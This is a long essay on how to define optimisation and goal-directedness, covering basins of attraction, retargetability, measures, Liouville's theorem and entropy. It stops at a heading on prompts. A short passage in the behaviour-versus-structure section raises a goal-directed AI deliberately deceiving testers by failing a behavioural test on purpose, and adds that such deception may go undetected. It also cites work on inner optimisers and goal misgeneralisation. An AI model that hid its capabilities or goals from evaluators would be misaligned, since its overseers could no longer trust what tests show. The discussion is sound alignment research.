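*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* formally defines retargetability for patterns on a board. A pattern p is retargetable for a set of goals if there is one set of contexts C such that, for every goal P in the set, some small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for P within C. A system is more retargetable if it has more possible goals, needs smaller changes to switch between them, and succeeds in more contexts.

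Retargetability can separate the two noughts-and-crosses players in Shah's example, which play identically from every position. Changing only the calculating player's rule for what counts as a win would make it lose on purpose, while the player with the table would need new entries throughout. The toaster also fails the retargetability test, since no small change would make it produce a quite different result.

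But a *glider gun*, one of Vika and Kumar's own examples, meets the criterion. It is a pattern in the Game of Life that repeatedly emits gliders. Rotating it can send the gliders into any quarter of the board, and a rotation is a small change if changes are measured by their simplicity. The gun is therefore retargetable for four goals, although it just emits gliders in whichever direction it faces.

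The constant program also passes, because changing 1.414 to 1.732 sends every estimate to the square root of three, but whoever makes the change has to know the new answer. In Flint's program, replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3 is enough. The same kind of change works for any positive number below 250, beyond which the steps are too large for the estimate to settle. A stricter criterion could count a change only if it is much shorter to describe than a new system. That would exclude the constant program, since describing the new constant takes nearly as long as describing the whole program.

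Vika and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness may conflict. One of their examples is a Turing machine (a simple general-purpose computer) built as a pattern on the board. It is highly retargetable because changing its input changes its result. But something else on the board might also change the input, and the machine would then miss its original target.

The conflict arises only if the surroundings can change p's target. Suppose some context turns p into a version with a different target, and no run can satisfy both targets. Then p can't be robust for its original target in any set of contexts that includes that one. But a thermostat behind a locked cover, for example, can be easy to adjust for whoever has the key and still hold its temperature when anyone else tries to change it. Vika and Kumar leave open how far the two properties trade off in general.

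The conflict matters if someone makes retargetability a requirement for having a goal. A system that protected its target from every change would be better at reaching that target but harder to redirect, so the requirement could exclude the most persistent systems.

### Requiring learning

In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy says that Flint's definition leaves out learning. She describes agency as optimisation plus learning, so an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without the learning condition, she argues, a theory of the risks from optimisation would have to cover pandemics, runaway global warming and the possible collapse of the vacuum by a particle accelerator, which need very different solutions from the risks of AI.

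Success across many worlds isn't enough by itself, because a ball rolls downhill in valleys of any shape. The harder cases are worlds that look alike at the start but require different actions. Suppose a system faces two identical levers, and only the left one delivers food in half the worlds, while only the right one does in the other half. A system that always pulls the left lever fails in half the worlds. Over a hundred rounds, one that alternates blindly gets food fifty times in every world, and one that remembers what happened gets food at least ninety-nine times. A ball has nothing comparable to memory, since it only follows the slope beneath it.

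The constant program fails for the same reason, because nothing that happens during a run can change its answer. The toaster, the rocket and the falling planets also fail for this reason. Kosoy's condition is therefore the best of the six at excluding the cases that started the argument.

Her condition excludes pandemics less clearly than she suggests. She describes bacteria as optimising for infection, but bacterial populations also evolve resistance to drugs that their ancestors never encountered. If natural selection counts as learning, an evolving population satisfies her condition even though no single bacterium learns anything. If it doesn't count, she needs a definition of "learning" that explains why, and success across unfamiliar worlds can't be that definition. The condition is also stricter than the cybernetic accounts of goal-directedness, which count a heat-seeking missile as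 goal-directed even though it follows its target by a fixed rule.

### Accepting that attractors optimise

Flint and Dovetail don't think these cases require changing the test. *Defining optimization* admits that most definitions will count a simple system as optimising whenever it starts in a basin of attraction, and that this seems wrong to people who expect optimisation to be surprising or impressive. Dovetail accepts the result and regards agents as the more interesting class of optimisers.

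Flint draws a similar boundary, treating goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. A robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is both, while a tree is only an optimising system. A neural network that identifies faces in pictures is neither, though it is an AI system. Flint suspects that people hesitate to call a tree an optimising system because they expect to find a central mind with intentions, as they believe they have themselves. He thinks that most optimising systems have no such mind and that human minds are less centralised than people suppose.

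This reply avoids conditions invented only to exclude the marble. It also avoids making the definition empty, which Nagel feared, since the satellite and the capped bottle still fail the test. López-Díaz and Gershenson also separate the two ideas, but they do so differently. They treat goal-directedness as the maintenance of a living organisation, and say that agency begins when such an organisation adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

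Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a system has a goal. Kosoy complains that Flint calls agents a distinct class without explaining what distinguishes them. She also asks for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, noting that his example is a tree. The closest example in his essay is the square-root program, which optimises by his definition and is clearly not an agent, but few people would call it AI.

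## Goal-directed systems that fail the test

Some systems that seem to optimise or to have goals fail the test. A commenter on *The ground of optimization* gave the example of a program that minimises a function by algebra. It works out a formula for the slope and solves for the point where the slope is zero. For 3x² − 12x + 20, the slope is 6x − 12, so the program returns 2. It doesn't reach this answer by improving an earlier estimate, so an investigator has no starting estimate to vary.

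The commenter's broader objection was that Flint's definition requires time, whereas an ordinary optimisation problem is only to find the x that gives the best value of f(x). When Flint asked why this counted against the definition, the commenter answered that it would be surprising if time had to come in when it isn't part of the original problem. The commenter also gave the example of a system that tests many possible choices in parallel and then picks the best. Someone else in the discussion suggested calling such systems *maximisers* and keeping "optimiser" for things that improve on an initial state.

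That is a reasonable use of words, but the difference can be very slight. Gradient descent on the same function replaces x with x − s(6x − 12), where s is the step size, so each step multiplies the distance from 2 by 1 − 6s. If s is 0.15, the distance shrinks to a tenth at every step and the program passes the test easily. If s is 1/6, the starting estimate cancels out, because x − (6x − 12)/6 is 2, and the program reaches 2 in one step from anywhere. A programmer who noticed this could delete x from the calculation, leaving the algebraic solver. It would be odd if deleting a redundant variable turned an optimiser into something else.

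The starting point could instead be whatever number was in memory where the solver writes its answer. The solver then passes the test, since it replaces any number with 2. But a program that always writes 2 also passes, for the same reason as the program that always prints 1.414.

### Varying the problem

The solver does much better than the constant program if the investigator varies the problem. For every function ax² + bx + c with a positive, the solver returns −b/(2a), the point where the function is lowest. A program that always writes 2 is right only when b equals −4a. Varying the problem also fits Kosoy's view that an agent can steer a whole class of worlds.

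The change requires no new definition. If a state is a function paired with the current answer, the target set contains the pairs in which the answer minimises the function. The solver moves almost every other pair into that set.

Unfortunately, any program that does arithmetic correctly also passes. A program that adds p and q returns the number that minimises (x − p − q)². More generally, a program that correctly computes some quantity g returns the number that minimises (x − g)². Flint's face-identifying network, which he doesn't class as an optimising system, would pass too if it made few errors on a wide range of pictures. The test would then measure whether a system gets the right answer rather than whether it optimises.

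Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a program's input specifies an objective, so requiring one wouldn't be enough to exclude these programs. The numbers a, b and c specify an objective for the solver, while p and q seem to be plain data. But someone could also read p and q as shorthand for the function (x − p − q)². Given that function, the solver would return exactly what the adding program returns.

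The solver also can't recover from changes made while it runs. Computing −b/(2a) takes several operations, and if someone overwrites an intermediate result, the answer comes out wrong. Flint was interested in the square-root program because it does correct such changes. Anyone who counts the solver as an optimiser also has to give up the requirement that optimisers correct them.

### Things that aren't there

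In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal-object. A person may search the house for keys that are at the office. Their arrival rate is zero, because they won't find the keys whichever room they start in, yet they are clearly looking for them. The case is especially difficult for the feedback account, because signals from the keys can't guide the search if the keys aren't there.

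If we weaken "tends to improve" to "tries to improve", we have to explain "tries" without assuming goal-directedness, because trying already means acting with a goal. One explanation is that the person is trying to find the keys if they would have found them had the keys been in the house. An experimenter can check this by putting the keys in various rooms and seeing whether the search ends when the person finds them and continues when the person finds an umbrella instead.

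This test uses only behaviour. It is the original test with a wider range of starting points, such as one where the starving animal is given a bush of berries. It provides good evidence about the keys, but it falls short of a definition, as shown by Tugby's cat, which would have abandoned the mouse for salmon.

Impossible goals, which Ehring discussed in 1984, are a harder case for the test. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. The circle-squarers would have failed in any circumstances, so an experimenter can't arrange ones in which they succeed.

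Behaviour can reveal very little in such cases. Suppose three programs each look for a whole number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by 7. One looks for a remainder of 3, another for 5 and another for 6. Each tests the numbers from 0 to 6, which covers every case, and reports that it found nothing, because squares only leave remainders of 0, 1, 2 or 4. All three test the same numbers in the same order and print the same message. But if someone tampers with the arithmetic so that one square seems to leave a remainder of 5, the program looking for 5 stops and reports success, while the other two carry on.

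That suggests we can define "tries" without presupposing a goal, by saying that a program tries to get whatever result would make it stop. To apply this definition, the experimenter has to intervene inside the program. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on interventions, to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. A stopping condition isn't enough by itself, because a rocket engine stops when its tank is empty but isn't trying to empty it.

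### Agents who are bad at it

A beginner who loses nearly every game of chess is still trying to win, but she fails a test that counts wins. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* includes some minimum competence in what it calls behavioural goal-directedness. She may still pass an easier test. If she usually beats an opponent who moves at random, she is doing better than chance, and the investigator can credit her with a goal without defining "trying".

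Testing an agent on easier problems doesn't reveal its goal if its mistakes are systematic. A hiker who wants to reach a village to the north, but whose compass is reversed, will walk south from every starting point. According to the test, his goal is to go south. With a working compass, he would turn round. We might therefore say that an agent is trying to do whatever it would do if its mistakes were corrected.

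To apply this, the investigator has to know which changes correct a mistake and which change the goal. Suppose a programmer copying Flint's square-root program types a plus sign instead of a minus, so that each step adds the slope. If the estimate starts between −√2 and √2, it now moves to 0, a local maximum of (x² − 2)², and if it starts further out, it grows in size without limit. The result could be described as a failed program for making (x² − 2)² smaller or a sensible one for making it larger. Restoring the minus sign would be a repair under the first description and a change of goal under the second, although the code is identical. In this case, even inspecting the code doesn't settle which description is right; the plus sign is a mistake because the programmer wanted a square root.

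### Goals that depend on the start

Ducklings tend to follow the first large moving thing they see after hatching, whether it is a duck or a person. An investigator who varies where they hatch will therefore find no common destination, and the ducklings will seem to fail the test in the same way as the billiard balls.

We can describe the duckling's goal without the notion of trying. A duckling's state includes whatever it has imprinted on, so the target set can be all the states in which the duckling is near that thing. If someone carries the duckling away, it comes back, whereas the billiard balls don't return to anything. Letting the target depend on the start makes it easier to fit an objective to the result, but the rule that ducklings stay near whatever they imprinted on is short and predicts what new ducklings will do.

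Another commenter on Flint's essay imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which drops that goal once something disturbs the pieces. The AI might go to great lengths to guard the board, but it has this goal only if the pieces start in the right position, so it never moves them there from another one. Its target set is therefore no smaller than its basin, and it fails Flint's definition.

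"Tends to improve" could become "tends to stop things getting worse". A tester could threaten the board in different ways and compare how often the pieces stay in place with and without the AI. This wording would include the guardian without mentioning trying, but it would also include the bottle cap.

### Mistakes and giving up

Some recent accounts of goal-directedness treat failure as central. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directed actions are subject to standards. They have to happen only when the organism needs them, be strong enough but not too strong, and be directed at the right thing. None of this requires consciousness or intention. Their main example is blood clotting, where someone may bleed to death if a clot fails to form, or have an artery blocked if one forms unnecessarily.

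Clotting can go wrong like this because platelets, the blood cells that start it, detect injuries only indirectly. An injury exposes a protein called collagen, and platelets respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on it. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, meaning a physical sign of something that may require action. Other markers indicate when to stop. Mistakes and mimicry are possible because markers for different things can resemble one another.

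Markers explain how behaviour can be directed at an object that isn't there. A male bee tries to mate with an orchid that resembles a female because the bee is responding to a marker, which can be present without a female. An experimenter can present the marker and the object separately to find out which one starts the action, without assuming anything about what the bee is trying to do.

The standard of correctness is harder to explain. For clotting, it comes from survival, so Hill and colleagues can replace "what the system tries to do" with "what the organism needs". But they accept that not every goal serves survival, and survival doesn't explain why a failed attempt to square the circle counts as a failure. For a bird that builds its nest before it has chicks, they refer instead to an internal standard that the nest can fall short of. This is in slight tension with their aim of describing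 goal-directedness without deciding in advance what mechanism produces it. They note that biologists are still investigating whether nest-building needs memory and learning or only simple rules.

Barandiaran and Rama require an action to begin in a way that relates it to a goal. While it is under way, the agent has to compensate for disturbances or switch strategy. The action also has to end meaningfully, which can mean that the agent recognises success and moves on, persists, or abandons the action coherently.

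An arrival rate counts all failures together, but giving up can be evidence that a person had a goal, depending on why they gave up. Someone who searches every room for the keys and gives up has failed to find them, and so has someone who falls asleep on the stairs, but only the first stopped for a reason connected with the keys. An experimenter could test for such reasons by giving the searcher new information. Learning that the keys are at the office should end the search, while learning that it is raining should not.

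Barandiaran and Rama's own example is the *A-not-B error*. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy at A watches someone hide it at B and still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant meets their conditions and that the error is one of poor coordination among the infant's goals and patterns of movement. But an observer has to identify the goal before applying the conditions. On their view goals are attractors, and a hand that keeps going to A looks very much like one with an attractor at A, so an observer who knew only the hand's path might conclude that the infant had succeeded.

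### Behaviour or structure

Knowing what is going on inside the system would help in many of these cases. But Adam Shimi, a co-author of the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. He wanted to use the concept to predict whether AI systems would be safe and competitive, and those properties depend only on what a system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems could be equally safe and competitive but differ in goal-directedness, which would make the prediction unreliable.

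A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because goal-directedness may be a cause of the behaviour. My own example is a wet pavement. How slippery it is depends only on how wet it is, and rain is a good predictor of slipperiness. But we wouldn't define rain as wetness of the pavement, since a hose can make it just as wet. Similarly, having a goal may be one of several causes of dangerous behaviour. I think the reply succeeds against the argument, but a behavioural definition might still be useful.

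Shimi accepted most of the criticism. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he writes that researchers should not ignore a system's structure, since studying it is probably the only tractable way to predict what the system will do. He still holds that people care about goal-directedness because of a range of behaviours, and that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce them. He admits that it may be impossible to describe that range precisely.

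A reader of that post pointed out that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of, for example to deceive someone, so it could fail the test on purpose. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to pursue its goal to achieve it. But the trials might end before then, and Shimi was not sure that anyone could detect the deception.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes a structural definition instead, under which an agent is goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The post claims that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Its example is a maze-solver that uses good rules of thumb and one that searches systematically, following each path to a dead end and then backing up. Shimi replied that the two solvers would match only in the mazes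 someone had tried, and that if they matched in every possible situation, the internal difference would be irrelevant.

Shah's two noughts-and-crosses players support Shimi's view, because they behave differently as soon as the rules change. The remainder programs are a harder case, because the one looking for 3 and the one looking for 5 behave differently only if someone tampers with their internals. Shimi could fairly answer that this difference doesn't matter for safety. It does matter for identifying what each program is looking for, so the choice between the two kinds of definition depends partly on which question one wants to answer.

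*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser entirely by its structure. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but runs no search, so it isn't an optimiser, although the person who designed it was. Plants aren't optimisers either, because they only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Flint's tree is therefore an optimising system but not an optimiser in this sense.

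Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective inside a system from its *behavioural objective*, which an observer with a perfect method would infer from its behaviour. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, if only the trivial one that scores 1 for doing what the brick does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that actually searches to be more likely to have an informative behavioural objective.

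Several of the systems that failed the test count as optimisers if we define optimisers by internal search. The chess beginner qualifies if she compares a few moves and picks the one she thinks best, even if her judgement is poor. The system that tests many choices in parallel also qualifies, although it has no starting point to improve. The algebraic solver still doesn't qualify. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best, and the solver evaluates none, even though a, b and c explicitly specify its objective.

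Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their underlying worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, but think it unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on how much a system can achieve with rules of thumb that an earlier search produced, which *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* lists as an open question. If such rules can achieve a great deal, a system could reliably bring about a complicated result in many different environments without doing any search itself.

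## Measuring the basin and the target

Flint's definition calls for a broad basin and a small target set, so applying it requires a way to compare the sizes of sets of states. Counting works when there are finitely many states, but it fails for a continuous quantity, because there are as many numbers between 0 and 1 as between 0 and 100. It also fails in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, where the board has no edges and a set of contexts can be infinite. These cases require a *measure*, a rule that gives each set of states a size. A measure that gives the set of all states a size of 1 is a probability distribution.

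Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, depend on such a measure as well as on an ordering of states. For a final state s,

bits of optimisation = −log₂(the share of all states that are at least as good as s).

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair applies the formula to three coin flips, ranked by the number of heads. Three heads get three bits, but two heads get only one, since half of the eight outcomes have at least two heads. The formula also gives one bit to an ordinary state in the middle of the ranking. This bothers Altair slightly, but he expects only differences between states to matter, as with voltages.

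If a process takes a whole basin into a target set, the same formula measures how small the target is relative to the basin, in bits: −log₂(size of target ÷ size of basin).

### One process, three answers

Suppose a process takes every x between 0.001 and 16 to a value below 0.002. The number of bits depends on how the investigator spreads the starting points over that range:

| Starts spread evenly in | Share of starts already below 0.002 | Bits |
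|---|---|---|
| x | about 1 in 16,000 | 14.0 |
| log x | about 1 in 14 | 3.8 |
| 1/x | about 1 in 2 | 1.0 |

The range from 0.001 to 16 covers nearly fourteen doublings. Spreading the starting points evenly in log x gives each doubling an equal share, so the target, which spans one doubling, gets about one-fourteenth of them. Spreading them evenly in x puts half in the last doubling, from 8 to 16, and almost none in the first. Using 1/x can also be reasonable. If x is the period of a vibration in seconds, 1/x is its frequency, and an engineer could use either.

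The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between two processes. Suppose a second process takes every x in the same range to a value between 15 and 16. If starting points are spread evenly in x, the first process scores 14 bits and the second scores 4. If they are spread evenly in log x, the first scores 3.8 bits and the second scores 7.2.

The three rows of the table differ only in the probabilities initially assigned to the states. Altair writes in a footnote to the draft that the measure doesn't matter, because stretching or shrinking the axis leaves the bits unchanged as long as the states stay in the same order. That is true if the probabilities move with the states, so an investigator who draws starts evenly in x and then plots them on a logarithmic axis still gets 14 bits. But the footnote doesn't specify which probabilities to begin with.

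### Averages, dimensions and descriptions

Averaging the gain over many starts, as Altair does in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, doesn't avoid the problem. If the process above leaves every x at exactly 0.002, its average gain is 12.5 bits with starts spread evenly in x, and 2.4 with starts spread evenly in log x. (A random start is already worth 1.44 bits on average, whichever of the two the investigator uses.)

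The same draft considers measuring robustness one dimension at a time. For a glider gun on an otherwise empty board, one could flip each cell in turn, run the board for 1,000 generations and count the gliders. Altair hadn't run this experiment, but he expected most flips either to make no difference or to wreck the gun. For continuous quantities, one could measure how fast the optimisation falls as each quantity changes, but changes in a particle's position and momentum have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. He prefers to put a probability distribution over the starts and look at the spread of results, which again requires choosing a distribution.

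Flint's scale of robustness has a similar problem, because the number of dimensions along which a system can recover depends on how the investigator describes the system. For example, two carts on a rail might be joined by a spring and slowed by friction, so that they always settle one metre apart. An investigator who records each cart's position will find recovery along two dimensions, because the gap returns to a metre whichever cart is moved. Recording the midpoint and the gap instead will show recovery along only one, because moving the midpoint doesn't change the gap.

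Description length seems to offer a less arbitrary measure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a state is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests using it by default because an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about either. For the Game of Life, one could halve a board's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description.

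Weighting outcomes by description length would change which ones count as small targets. In a 10-by-10 patch of cells, counting all patterns equally gives every pattern a score of 100 bits. If the shortest program for "all dead" takes 12 bits, weighting by description length lowers that outcome's score to about 12, while a patch with no regularity stays near 100. This fits the intuition that a board dying out isn't much of an achievement. But it also lowers the score of orderly outcomes that someone worked hard to produce, such as a regular grid of planted trees. The lengths also depend somewhat on the programming language, and no program can compute them for every state.

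*Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines another proposal based on description length, by the researcher John Wentworth, in which the goal determines the code. States with higher utility get shorter descriptions, one bit shorter for each extra unit, so raising expected utility is the same as shortening the expected description. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the best outcome's description is two bits shorter than the worst's. Doubling the utilities would make it four bits shorter without changing any choice the agent makes.

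### A volume that cannot shrink

For physical systems, mechanics suggests measuring a set of states by its volume, where each state consists of the positions and momenta of all the particles. By *Liouville's theorem*, this volume stays constant as a closed system runs, even if the set stretches into long threads like a drop of ink in stirred water.

The proof is short for a single position q and momentum p. If H is the energy, the laws of motion are

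dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A small region of states grows or shrinks at a relative rate of ∂/∂q(∂H/∂p) − ∂/∂p(∂H/∂q). The order of differentiation does not matter, so the two terms are equal and the rate is zero.

A closed system therefore can't take a basin into a target set with a smaller volume. If an attractor has to be smaller than its basin, a closed system has no attractor in its full state space. This is awkward for *The ground of optimization*, which requires both a closed system and a small target. Flint has a good reason to require a closed system. He wants to study complete systems, so that nobody mistakes an inert object for an optimiser when something outside it is doing the optimising. But in his sealed chamber, the states with a finished house must take up at least as much volume as the states from which the builders began. The heat that the builders give off makes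 this possible.

The ball in the valley, which friction brings to rest wherever it starts, seems to be an exception only if the model leaves out the molecules of the ball, the ground and the air. In a standard model without them, where friction reduces velocity at a rate of 10% per second, any region of positions and velocities shrinks about 22,000-fold in 100 seconds. Friction makes these molecules move faster, and in a model that includes them, no region shrinks.

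Before its formal definition, Flint's essay describes optimisation as a process in which the configuration of "some part of the universe" moves towards a small target. Liouville's theorem doesn't rule this out if only the bricks have to end up in a small set of arrangements.

The volume measure settles some disputes about how to measure x. If x is the position of a particle in a box, equal lengths contain equal volumes, and the process that lowers x below 0.002 scores 14 bits. If x is a number in a computer's memory, each pattern of zeros and ones takes up roughly the same volume. Computers space floating-point numbers roughly evenly in log x, so the process scores 3.8 bits. This spacing is also why the square-root program succeeded from 75% of an interval but from fewer than 2% of representable numbers. However, no closed system contracts under the volume measure, the one measure that physics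 singles out, so an investigator who adopts it still has to leave part of the system out.

### Where the starting point goes

When the range of possible values for some variables shrinks, information about their starting values must end up in other variables. In an example from *Measuring Optimization Power*, a switch determines whether the world survives, and someone forces it to 1 without anyone knowing whether it started at 0 or 1. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the two possible starting positions must leave different traces, such as the presence or absence of a photon of waste heat.

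Reversibility also limits what such an operation can achieve. Suppose a record, which can be blank or marked, stores the trace. One reversible rule for setting the switch is:

| Switch and record at the start | Switch and record at the end |
|---|---|
| 0, blank | 1, marked |
| 1, blank | 1, blank |
| 0, marked | 0, marked |
| 1, marked | 0, blank |

The switch always ends at 1 if the record starts blank and at 0 if it starts marked. Over all four starts, the switch ends at 1 exactly half the time, so the rule has no tendency towards either setting. It counts as setting the switch reliably only if the investigator always starts with a blank record and ignores the record's final state.

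Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, builds a general account of goals on this point. Her first example is DNA replication. The nucleotides, which are the building blocks of DNA, may begin almost anywhere in the cell's fluid, but they end in the order that the copied strand requires. Many starting arrangements lead to nearly the same final one, so the nucleotides' *entropy* falls. (Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of states the system could be in, when all are equally likely.)

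When an enzyme puts a nucleotide in place, the enzyme's shape changes in a way that carries information about where the nucleotide came from. The enzyme has to regain its working shape before it can place another, so it has to pass that information on. The cell as a whole takes in glucose and oxygen, which are orderly, and gives out carbon dioxide, water and heat, which can be arranged in many more ways. Samengo concludes that anything that reaches a goal repeatedly needs a supply of order and an outlet for waste, and so has a kind of metabolism even if it isn't alive.

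She uses Maxwell's demon, a creature from a nineteenth-century thought experiment, to show why the system's border matters. The demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules begin, they all end up on the left, so the gas behaves as if shrinking were its goal. But the demon has to record what it did with each molecule, and its memory fills with information about where they started. Entropy falls if the observer counts only the gas as the system, but stays the same if the observer includes the demon's memory.

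Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, adds a case in which an agent already knows the state of its surroundings, so it can put them in order without adding to its memory or having anything outside absorb the information. Suppose the agent holds an accurate copy of the switch's setting and flips the switch only when the copy reads 1. The switch always ends at 0 and the copy is unchanged. But this method would fail a test that varies starting points, because if an experimenter flips the switch without altering the copy, the agent leaves the switch at 1. To recover from changes it didn't know about, an agent has to measure again or release the unknown information as heat.

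Discarding requires no knowledge. The program that always sets its estimate to 1.414 contracts every possible estimate to one value without looking at any of them. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so overwriting an unknown 64-bit number at room temperature releases at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. (Samengo gives the minimum as kT, which is somewhat too high.)

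*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd. A controller that observes its surroundings can reduce their entropy by more than the best blind controller could, but the extra reduction, in bits, is at most the information it has about them. A large contraction is therefore evidence that a system models its surroundings only to the extent that it exceeds what the best blind controller could achieve. The constant program's contraction does not exceed that at all.

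### How much is up to the observer

Samengo argues that if the universe is fully specified, its entropy is zero and stays zero, so a complete description contains no goals. Goals appear when an observer decides what to track and what to ignore. For example, a plant seems to grow towards something because we count the new leaves each spring as part of the plant, but not the dirt left on the ground each autumn. In her view, purposeful agents are constructs that observers use to predict a world too detailed to follow.

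The first part of this argument is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than she draws. Observers choose which variables to track, but not how those variables behave. Someone who tracks the positions of billiard balls won't find them converging on one arrangement, even if they want to. Samengo partly acknowledges this when she imagines that the demon doesn't work at weekends. An observer who thinks the gas wants to shrink will then make wrong predictions on those days. Speed similarly depends on what it is measured against, but the person measuring it doesn't invent it.

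She also claims that entropy reduction and goal-directed behaviour always go together. A familiar objection is that the marble in its bowl reduces entropy without having a goal. A card dealer who shuffles a new pack does have a goal, but increases the entropy of the card order from zero to about 226 bits. One could answer that the right variable is whether the pack is well shuffled, which goes from "no" to "yes" every time, but that variable only seems right because we already know what the dealer wants.

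Not every choice of variables gives a usable test. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, asks when a detailed dynamics gives a definite rule for how a coarser description changes. It does so only if states with the same coarse description continue to share one as they evolve. The positions of billiard balls, for example, don't determine their later positions, which also depend on their velocities. Butterfield discusses how to repair such failures by redefining the coarse states. For a basin, the failure means that the same apparent starting point sometimes leads to the target and sometimes doesn't. The square-root program with hidden momentum had this problem, and including the momentum in the state fixed it.

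Daniel C objects to making entropy depend on what an observer believes. How much more the demon can sort depends on its free memory, which doesn't grow when someone else changes their mind. He proposes *algorithmic entropy*, which in the simplest case is the Kolmogorov complexity of the state. The demon can compress its records to free memory only if they contain a pattern. He cites an argument that the choice of programming language makes little difference in realistic cases.

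This removes the observer's probability distribution, but the result still depends on how the observer divides up the world. Daniel C begins by dividing the universe into an agent, the subsystem it is optimising and everything else, and uses a coarse description of the states throughout. *Measuring Optimization Power* attributes the division to our preferences, since we care about the switch but not the photon. If we cared equally about every detail of the world, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimisation.

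### The universe, and the very long run

The universe as a whole has nothing outside it to receive the information. It seems to have a target, since it tends toward maximum disorder under the second law of thermodynamics. But Flint argues that nearly all its possible configurations are close to maximum disorder, so the target is almost as large as the basin. He concludes that the universe is either an extremely weak optimising system or not one at all.

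The number of bits a target is worth depends on the measure. For 100 gas molecules in a box, a target of 40 to 60 molecules in the left half includes about 96% of all arrangements, so reaching it is worth 0.05 bits if every arrangement has equal weight. If each possible number of molecules on the left, from 0 to 100, has equal weight instead, the target covers 21 of 101 values and reaching it is worth 2.3 bits.

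Liouville's theorem gives a stricter answer than Flint's when sets of starting points are measured by volume. Suppose a closed system's available states have a finite total volume, and starting points are drawn uniformly from all of it. The starting points that put the system in a target set at a given later time have the same total volume as the target set. The fraction of runs in the target at that time therefore equals the target's share of the total volume, just as if the state had been redrawn at random. This holds for every target and every time, so no closed system is even weakly optimising when tested over its whole state space. Gas released from the left half of a box spreads out, but starting points with all the gas on the left are extremely rare, and an equally rare set of spread-out starting points leads to all the gas being on the left.

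Many closed systems are also *ergodic*: over a long enough time, almost every trajectory spends time in each region in proportion to that region's volume. *Defining optimization* remarks that optimisation is in some sense impossible in such systems, because everything eventually spreads out. A trajectory that reaches the target will eventually leave it and later return. This is compatible with the optimisation we see because these changes can take so long. If 100 molecules took up a new random arrangement a billion times a second, all of them would be in the left half of their container about once in 40 trillion years.

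Flint's time limit T avoids this problem, and the exact choice of T usually doesn't affect the conclusion. A house takes months to build and decades to fall down, so any T between a year and a decade leads to the same conclusion, and an investigator can report that range. The range is much narrower for a sandcastle that takes an afternoon to build and lasts until the tide comes in. But a time limit deals only with decay. Liouville's theorem holds over any length of time, so the investigator still has to choose which variables count.

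Flint's other remedy, an external power source, opens the system and so removes the obstacle, provided that heat can also escape. In a perfectly insulated chamber with unlimited electricity, heat would build up and eventually kill the builders.

If a system reaches its target and later leaves it, the investigator may also want one score for the whole run. They can't average over time using only an ordering of states, because an ordering ranks moments without measuring how much better one is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that one can only pick a particular rank, such as the worst moment or the median one, and that this choice is another free parameter. For example, a sandcastle that stands for most of the day and then collapses is a success if scored by its median moment, but a failure if scored by its worst moment after it was finished.

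## Applying the test to AI systems

To test whether an AI system is robust to its starting point, an investigator first has to decide what the starting point is. It could be the random *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) with which a neural network begins its training. It could be the *prompt*, the text a trained language model receives at the start of a run. Or it could be the state of whatever the system acts on, such as a maze, a website or a stock portfolio.

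### Varying the initial weights

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, so training resembles Flint's square-root program with millions or billions of weights in place of x. Training lowers the *loss*, a score for the network's errors. If it does so from nearly every random set of initial weights, training is optimising. It doesn't follow that the trained network has a goal, since the square-root program also optimises and its result is only a number, 1.41421.

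Repeating the training can still show what sort of network it tends to produce. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play simple video games by being rewarded for success. In each game the agents picked up an unintended habit, and the same habit appeared when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights. The habit therefore came from the training set-up, not from one unlucky set of weights. But to find out what an individual agent was pursuing, the researchers had to keep its weights fixed and change the game.

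### Changing the prompt

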